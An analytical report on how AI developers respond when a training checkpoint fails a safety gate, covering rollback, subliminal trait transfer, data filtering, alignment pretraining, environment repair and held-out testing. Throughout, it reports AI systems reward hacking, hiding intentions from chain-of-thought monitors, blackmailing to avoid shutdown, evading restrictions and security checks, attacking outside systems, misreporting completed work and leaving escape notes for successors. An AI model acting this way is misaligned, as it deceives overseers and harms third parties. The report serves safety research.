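Model-written text can make up a large part of a training set. The pipelines in *K2-Horizon* produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining (a token is a word or part of a word). Weight averaging is also easy to overlook. The same team began mid-training its largest model from the average of four checkpoints taken 1,500 steps apart. If only the last checkpoint had a fault, it would still contribute a quarter of the average.

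Tracing is practical only if the developer has recorded which checkpoint produced each dataset and each set of grades. The developer can then list every model that used them and any models that learned from those models. Material produced before the fault appeared can probably stay, if the developer has dated the fault correctly. If the records are missing, the developer can run the failed test on every model that might be affected, but this will miss faults too weak for the test to detect.

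The most obvious danger is that a model trained on the failed checkpoint's output could copy its behavior, such as writing programs that cheat on their tests. A model can also learn to cheat from a grader that gives cheating high scores. The developer can find some of the cheating by reading the training material, but material that looks harmless may also pass on a trait.

### Evidence that traits pass through generated data

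Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design, in which researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the properly formatted numbers and train the student on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

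In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested a more worrying trait. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game of a chess task, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences and its probabilities for each next token. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from one altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

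Dubiński and colleagues also found that a student model could learn an ability from a teacher's text alone. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In another experiment, a student picked up part of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

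The effect is fragile, however. All of these students were trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the surrounding instructions. In one set of runs, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, but in only 12.9% without it. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. A developer that trains all of a model's weights therefore has less reason to expect this kind of transfer, though these experiments used small models and cannot rule it out in frontier models.

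A model can pass traits to another model through grades and probabilities as well as through text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), an initially aligned student wrote its own answers, and a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for the tokens in them. The student became misaligned, even when another model removed bad answers before each training update.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the student even less information. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge that preferred one animal gave each list a single score. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair, the researchers excluded two before training. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved reliably towards the judge's. In two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the score that differed between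 judges with different favourites, and the transfer disappeared.

These shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the names in the student's answers rarely changed. The students had fewer than two billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. When the judge favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the researchers found a reliable shift at some point in seven of 12 combinations, but two of the shifts that lasted to the end went against the judge's preference.

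Hidden transfer also depends on how the models are related. Dubiński and colleagues explain that in the original experiments, the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Kim and Choi likewise detected no reliable transfer from judges in another model family. These results are reassuring for unrelated models, but less so for a rollback, because the restored checkpoint and the failed one come from the same run. A developer may want to save time by training the restored model on the failed checkpoint's best answers, but that would recreate the conditions in which hidden transfer is most likely. It is safer to leave out all of the failed checkpoint's answers, because reading them and deleting the bad ones is not enough protection.

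### Public cases, and the GPT-4o withdrawal

Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview in February 2026 is the only clear public case of a frontier developer returning a run to an earlier checkpoint because of bad behaviour. Anthropic lost three days, but the behaviour, reward hacking, was recent, so the case is little guide to how much time a developer would lose by removing an older fault. When OpenAI announced its summer pause in August, it did not mention returning to an earlier checkpoint. There may have been other safety rollbacks, since outsiders would not see one more among dozens made for technical reasons.

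"Rollback" can also mean withdrawing a released version of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It returned users to an earlier, finished version. OpenAI didn't have to restart a training run, because it only had to change which weights ChatGPT used.

Rolling back a training run doesn't protect people who are already using a model from the discarded branch. If a developer finds the fault only after release, it may have to withdraw the model first, which protects users quickly. It may then have to return the run to an earlier checkpoint, because withdrawal doesn't repair the training that produced the fault.

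## Changing the data or the training objective

A restored checkpoint will probably fail again if it trains on the same material. The developer can change the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, or the tasks and rewards in RL. The choice depends partly on how far the run has gone. A few thousand new fine-tuning examples can correct some faults in a nearly finished model, whereas a new pretraining filter may require training a new model. Any of these changes can also teach the model to pass the test it failed without removing the fault.

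### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a capability failure depends on specialised knowledge, the developer can remove the documents that teach it and train a new model without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. A small classifier then judged the content of the documents that contained enough of these terms, which were fewer than 10% of the total. Because so few documents reached the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

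The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Before testing the models on multiple-choice questions, they had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

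The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing biology, even when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. Filtering therefore offers some protection even if someone steals the weights.

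Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what was left. The score on a four-option test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

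$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

Scores on ordinary tests did not drop significantly at the chosen filter setting. But the unfiltered model had little of the dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment provides less evidence about a model that has already failed a gate.

The same study shows that filters are hard to judge in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it as a second stage. The artificial documents probably differed too much from real pretraining text. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works, and this is cheap only at small scale.

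Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This limit matters most for models that can search the internet, although a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

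Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. In earlier experiments, models pretrained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with crime needs no precise knowledge. A model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Cyber ability like Astra's is probably also hard to filter out, because it develops from ordinary programming skill.

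### Adding text about well-behaved AI

To change how a model behaves, adding good text seems to work better than removing bad text. Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from this how an AI is expected to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They used other AI models to write millions of articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers intend. These made up about 1% of the training data.

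The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate only to 31%. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the added documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned the answers from the documents, which covered the same scenarios as the first set of questions.

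Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. When both models had the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other. The documents reduced average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. The loss varied by test. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining scored 55%, compared with 66% for the model without them.

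These results are encouraging, but the experiment was narrow. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and Tice and colleagues did not put their models through RL. The added text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. After fine-tuning, a model trained with extra text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary data, which is hard to explain.

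Anthropic may already use the method. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post by a long-standing advocate of it, reports that the company trains on documents in which an AI does the right thing in morally difficult situations.

### When a pretraining repair comes too late

Suppose dangerous documents are spread evenly through the pretraining data and a checkpoint fails when the run is 80% complete. Filtering the remaining data would remove only a fifth of those documents. The model has already trained on the rest and will keep most of what it learned. To get the full benefit of filtering, the developer has to train from scratch on filtered data, as both filtering studies did.

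The alternative is to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues point out that existing methods often leave some of the knowledge recoverable or damage useful abilities. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns of behaviour learned in pretraining are also hard to remove, and that developers should build safety in from the start. That is good advice for the next model, but it does little to help a developer whose current checkpoint has already failed.

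Filtering can still help partway through a run if most of the dangerous text comes late, for example in midtraining, because the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint and filter only the data that comes after it.

Adding good text late in training also works. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished training on 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more (about 0.2%), half of them from the new documents. After fine-tuning, the model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of scenarios, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout training. A developer can therefore try this on a failed checkpoint without repeating pretraining, though the test covered only simple choices.

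### Fine-tuning on better examples

A developer can change fine-tuning data faster than pretraining data, because the datasets are much smaller and each attempt takes hours or days. It first needs to detect the problem early enough to act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models, from 2025, were the first family that Anthropic tested for misalignment during training. Anthropic found several problems, including that models in fictional scenarios took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

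The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes how tests of early snapshots led Anthropic to change the model before release. One problem arose partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset, which it then restored. Developers should rule out this kind of error before designing a new fix, by comparing the data the run was supposed to use with the data it did use.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a small amount of good data realigned a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples. Plausibly, the bad training had changed how the model tended to behave without destroying its ability to behave well. However, the researchers had caused the fault themselves and knew exactly where it came from, whereas a developer whose model has picked up a fault over months of RL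 knows much less about its source.

### Repairs by automated researchers

AI systems can now search for these repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to repair: sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document or tool output. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

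The score came from three to five different tests of the same failure. For each test, the evaluation software measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair had closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a repair that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. This rewards changes in the model's general behaviour over tricks that work on one test. The software also rejected any repair that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

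For all ten failures, the best repair also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misconduct in an open-ended conversation with the model. Most of the methods trained the model on selected examples of its own answers, so they did not require a stronger model.

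The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, overtaking the best human idea after about six hours on average. But each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can search through many ideas quickly, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas.

One experiment comes close to repairing a real failed checkpoint. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one raised the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It contained about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

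This result does not show that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The researchers used the same Petri audits to guide the search and to produce the 65% score, so part of the improvement may be specific to those audits. The audits covered only the ten failures, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive long RL training on other tasks. Fixing one failure can also worsen another, so they rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten.

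Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In a few, they copied the format of a test into the training data or misdescribed a forbidden plan to the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. A developer that uses agents to repair a model should still review the repair as carefully as the model, because the agents are scored on the same tests that decide whether the model passes.

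### Repairing environments and graders

If the behaviour comes from RL, new fine-tuning examples may hide it for a while, but further RL can teach it again. The developer has to find out why the bad behaviour earned reward, and can use a simple calculation to work out where to look.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability $s$ and earns 1 point. Cheating also earns 1 point, unless the grader catches it, with probability $d$, and deducts $c$ points. On average, cheating pays better when

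$$1 - d(1 + c) > s.$$

If the deduction is 1 point and honest attempts at a task succeed 90% of the time, a grader that catches just over 5% of cheating is enough for honesty to score higher on average. With the same deduction, the grader must catch more than half of cheating on an impossible task, where $s = 0$. Broken and impossible tasks are therefore the most likely to teach cheating, and the developer should look for them first.

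The developer can remove these tasks, improve the grader, or give partial credit to a model that admits it could not finish. If admitting failure earns 0.3 points out of 1, the model scores higher on average by giving up on any task where its chance of success is below 30%. The developer therefore has to set the credit low enough that the model still tries hard tasks.

Experiments suggest that training a model in faulty environments can cause it to misbehave elsewhere too. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, it also attacked outside systems without permission to get a better score. It tampered with its own reward as well. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised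 attack in these tests.

This makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the real incidents. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the faulty tasks from the effect of a large amount of RL. It would be better to compare the model with a second one given the same RL without the opportunities to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) made that comparison at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models on coding tasks. Their results, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, were less consistent. Models often learned to cheat, but only some became more misaligned in other situations, and one became less so in one version of the experiment. The most affected models mainly got worse on one test, in which a model has the chance to frame a colleague. In one case, the comparison model also became slightly more misaligned,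 although it never had a chance to cheat. Repairing the environments would probably remove the cheating, but a developer should test separately for other bad behaviour, which the cheating may not have caused.

OpenAI and Anthropic both partly credit better RL for the improved behaviour of their later models. OpenAI lists more careful and consistent grading among the reasons for Astra's better behaviour. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its cyber incidents, but reported that a pattern it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models. It hypothesises, with some supporting evidence, that updated training environments are responsible. Neither company has published a test on a frontier model that changes only the environments.

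Repairing every environment may also be impossible. Large RL runs use many tasks, and a more capable model finds flaws that a weaker one missed. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own environments before using them, monitor what models do in training, and use general methods to limit the damage from any cheating that still occurs.

### Rewording the training prompt

One of these general methods is to ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on code that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs. Normally, the model would learn to write such code whenever someone asked for a program. The researchers reworded the training prompts to explicitly request code that passed only those tests. After training, the model was less likely to write such code when the prompt didn't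 request it.

The idea is that the request changes what the model learns from the behaviour. Training on an example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating in general if the request was for a working program, but if the request was for cheating, the example only shows the model following instructions. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt works better as an inoculation if it makes the model more likely to misbehave before this training. The developer can therefore choose among prompts quickly, before training on any of them.

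Inoculation does not repair the grader, so the model may still learn how to cheat and may do so when a prompt resembles those used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this effect in eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that were fine-tuned on insecure code, with an instruction to be malicious in every training prompt. The copies later misbehaved under some harmless instructions. A developer that used inoculation and then tested only under its usual instructions could miss the problem.

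The evidence from RL is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different endings to its instructions, ranging from a ban on cheating to an invitation to cheat. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and did so fastest when invited to. Inoculation is meant to reduce wider misbehaviour, but on two of the tests for it, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates. The study covered only one small model and six runs, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't prove that inoculation fails in RL.

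*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy. After inoculation, the model receives the training-time prompt again and learns to give the same good answers it would give without that prompt. The method depends on those answers being good. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training can strengthen a model's existing bad tendencies.

### Training until the test passes

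The main objection to training a failed checkpoint further is that the developer uses the same safety test to decide what to fix and when to stop. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target, and using the test this way makes it a target.

Part of the problem is luck. The checkpoint from the earlier example, with a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, has about a 12% chance of passing a 200-trial test that it should fail. Suppose the developer tries 50 repairs, none of which has any effect, and runs the same test after each. The chance that at least one repaired model passes is

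$$1 - 0.88^{50} \approx 0.998.$$

The developer would almost certainly find a "successful" repair. No model has to deceive anyone for this to happen.

Training can also teach the model something narrower than the developer wanted. A model trained to stop misleading users may learn to stop only in the kinds of conversation that appear in the test. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked against only one test per failure, the improvements did not carry over to other tests.

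The most worrying case is a model that learns to recognise tests. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, the models took far fewer of them but also became more aware that they were being tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a similar effect in a model that had learned to cheat. They told it in various ways that it was in a test, and its misbehaviour fell more than when they told it to act aligned. They used small samples and tried only two models, so they were not confident in the result. Even so, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise them.

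Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is especially risky. If a grader reads the chain of thought and penalises bad intentions, the model can avoid the penalty by having better intentions or by no longer writing the bad ones down. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that strong pressure of this kind led a model to conceal its intentions while it kept cheating. The developer then loses one of its best ways of noticing the fault, and its monitoring flags fewer problems than before.

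Developers can apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

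Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims there is little significant risk that contamination or Goodhart's law affected its alignment assessment. Any such claim depends on accurate records of what went into training, and the exposed reasoning shows that a developer can be wrong about this for months.

### Keeping some tests independent

Developers usually address this by using one set of tests to search for a repair and a separate, held-out set to judge it. In the example with 50 useless repairs, the model that passed by chance would pass a fresh test of 800 trials only about 0.2% of the time.

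If a team repeatedly revises a repair after failing a held-out test, the test gradually becomes part of the search and loses its value. Chen and colleagues used three layers of testing. Their agents worked towards one set of tests, and the researchers used a hidden test to choose which of the leading repairs to study further. They then ran Petri audits that had played no part in developing or choosing the repairs. A developer can do the same for a failed checkpoint, ideally with a separate team running the last layer and reporting only whether the model passed.

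The held-out test also has to differ from the others in substance. Rewording the same questions would catch a model that had memorised them, but not one that behaves well only in short conversations. If the original test used short conversations, the held-out test might use long tasks with tools.

Even then, all the tests may miss the same problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that alignment research by AI agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident in a model that it had failed to align. The danger is greatest where the work is hard to check, which may include designing new safety tests. Well-defined failures with several good tests are safer to hand to agents.

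### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

A developer can keep a model's reasoning useful as evidence by removing it from what the grader sees. Monitors can still read the reasoning and alert people, but their findings don't affect the reward. Given Anthropic's errors, the developer should also check that the separation works, for example by sending the grader the same answer twice with different reasoning attached and confirming that the score stays the same. Running this check automatically on every environment would have a good chance of catching the kind of error Anthropic missed.

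This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning but does not guarantee honest reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for one can affect the other. Golechha and colleagues rewarded models for passing tests and for formatting their reasoning correctly. Some models still reasoned as if they were solving the problem properly and then cheated in the answer. This was more common when the researchers applied a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, though they compared too few runs to be sure of the cause.

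Keeping training pressure off the reasoning also conflicts with using everything the monitors find. If a monitor reads the reasoning and finds cheating, the developer will want to stop rewarding it, but setting that attempt's reward to zero would put pressure on the reasoning again. It is safer to use the discovery to find the flaw in the environment that made the cheating possible, then fix it for every attempt.

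### Testing for the cause

A repair is more convincing if the developer can show that it removed the cause, which requires tests where the cause would affect the model's behavior. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat looked aligned in ordinary evaluations, which had no clear grader and offered nothing to gain by misbehaving, but it misbehaved when there was a score to pursue. A developer that suspects reward hacking therefore has to include tasks with a visible grader and an opportunity to cheat, or models with the fault will pass.

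Anthropic did something similar after its cyber incidents. It added a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. The exercise tests whether the model stops or exceeds that scope, which is the decision that went wrong in the incidents.

The developer should also compare the repaired model with a control, a second copy of the same checkpoint that gets the same amount of unrelated training. If only the repaired model improves, that is better evidence that the repair worked, especially if the improvement also appears under unfamiliar instructions and in long tasks.

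Finally, it should test both copies again after more RL. In one run at the UK AI Security Institute, a model learned to cheat, its reward fell almost to zero, and with further training it learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. A test while the reward was low would have found very little cheating.

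## Continuing to train while release stays blocked

A developer whose checkpoint fails a safety gate can continue the training run as planned and block only the release. This is the least disruptive option in the short term, because the cluster stays in use and the run loses no progress. But the company then has a model with a known fault, and its own staff may give that model more access than any customer would.

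### Why a developer might carry on

A model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, so it will fail any test of refusals, and that failure is weak evidence about the finished model. The same result near the end of RL is more worrying, because little training remains to correct it. A developer should therefore decide before the run which tests a checkpoint must pass at each stage.

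Blocking release while training continues is already OpenAI's ordinary rule for a model at the High level.

Later training may also correct the fault. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where the attack began, and added nearby systems that a model could attack instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Like the earlier comparison of the two models, this result suggests better training methods but does not show that more training would have fixed Sol.

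The developer can also learn from a faulty model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines suggest using checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the company's own sandboxes and find gaps. A strong checkpoint will find gaps that a weaker one misses. But a developer can also do this with the last checkpoint of a paused run, so this is mostly a reason to keep the model rather than to continue training it. Only further training can show whether the fault grows or fades.

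### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

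Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of the work may never find out that the model went too far.

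Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests it narrowly failed. The case shows that OpenAI's last gate can stop a model that already has a launch date. But the model was a candidate for release, so this is not an example of a developer continuing to train after a failed test halfway through a run.

OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model, the model that pretraining produces before any RL, and to build future GPT-6 models from it. Starting again from the base model would be a partial rollback, because OpenAI would keep the pretraining but discard the RL that went into GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI continues from GPT-6.1 Astra itself, the new training has to remove faults left by the old training. The phrase "same base model" fits a fresh start better. OpenAI dropped the product but kept the pretraining behind it, which also explains why news reports describe the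 decision differently. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) follows The New York Times in calling it a cancellation, while Rai writes that OpenAI shelved the release.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is only limited evidence that a developer will refuse to ship a model it has paid for. According to thezvi, Sam Altman told CNBC that such decisions are part of the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. GPT-6 Astra was also only weeks old, and thezvi argues that OpenAI could get by without releasing this version. Still, the decision left Anthropic in a strong position with its new Opus 5.5, so it probably put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage.

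GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, gave incomplete reports, a problem similar to one of the faults that had blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently found the remaining problem acceptable, but the model was still worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the base model that OpenAI had kept. If it did, more RL had not fully removed the fault, and if it didn't, the fault had reappeared in a different model. Either way, the case gives little support to the hope that later training will fix a problem.

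### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's long-horizon model fits this option more closely, because the company trained it further after it failed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that this unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. On July 20, OpenAI described what else the model had done during limited internal use.

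In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark that rewards training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit publicly, getting past restrictions meant to keep it off outside systems. OpenAI soon closed the submission. The information in it was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back because other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during an outside evaluation.

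In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told its user it was doing so.

OpenAI kept improving the model after it stopped staff from using it. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training for better memory produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Some of the bad behaviour therefore came from a lack of skill, which is where more training should help most. But some of it came from the model being more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones, which had usually given up when they met a restriction. This one kept looking for a way around it, and more of the training that made it persistent could easily have made that problem worse.

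OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI repeated a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

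That judgement should be treated with some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, for no good reason. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. These actions did little damage partly because they failed. The model's behavior also varies between runs, so a small set of repeated tasks can miss a rare but serious problem.

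OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company took down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its own progress. This is some evidence that a developer will accept a setback to its internal work, although OpenAI later brought the model back.

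thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but objects to the repair. If a model will break its restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task, catching each attempt cannot be a lasting solution, because later models will get better at it. He accepts that gradual deployment can work if the developer uses each incident to find the underlying problem. On his view, repeatedly patching the latest symptom amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's training on memory did address one cause, so the criticism is only partly right about this model. The monitor, however, limits the damage from the model's persistence without removing it.

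### Harm before release

A day after OpenAI published that account, it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model had attacked Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the public could not use the versions involved in either incident. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the attack to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database. Blocking release protects customers, but these incidents harmed or exposed people who had never used the models.

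Continued training can also make the same fault more dangerous. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks, and another month of training leaves that rate unchanged but makes the model better at finding security flaws. Those violations can then do much more damage. Astra shows how far cyber ability can advance in one generation. It scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during another test. A developer that keeps training therefore can't assume that the risk it measured at the failed gate will stay the same.

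Internal use is usually smaller than public use, but each agent may have more access. If a company's staff run 1% as many tasks as its customers would, and a failure inside the company could do 100 times as much damage, the expected harm is the same:

$$0.01 \times 100 = 1.$$

These figures are only illustrative. They show why a developer has to count what its agents can reach as well as how many people use them.

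People can misuse an unreleased model too. Transformer notes that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the protections of a public release. A malicious employee could use one for an attack, and a thief who stole its weights would not have to remove those protections first. There is no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model that its developer was holding back, so this argument rests on reasoning. That reasoning is sound because a release block doesn't prevent theft, and further training makes the weights more valuable.

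A faulty model could also damage its successors, a danger that is harder to measure. Developers increasingly use unreleased models to write their research code. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. A model could slightly alter an experiment or hide an inconvenient result without any larger plan, because oversight may get in the way of finishing its task. Reuters reported that one internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on escaping the company's restrictions. The notes are evidence that a model can try to influence its successors, but they do not show that any successor read them or changed because of them.

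### The pressure to release

Money already spent should not affect a decision about what to do next, because the developer can't get it back. The pressure to finish still grows, even for a developer that reasons perfectly well. Suppose a run costs 100 units in total and the finished model would be worth 150 if released and nothing if not. Leaving safety risks aside, it pays to continue when the chance of passing the final gate is

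$$p > \frac{\text{cost still to pay}}{\text{value if released}}.$$

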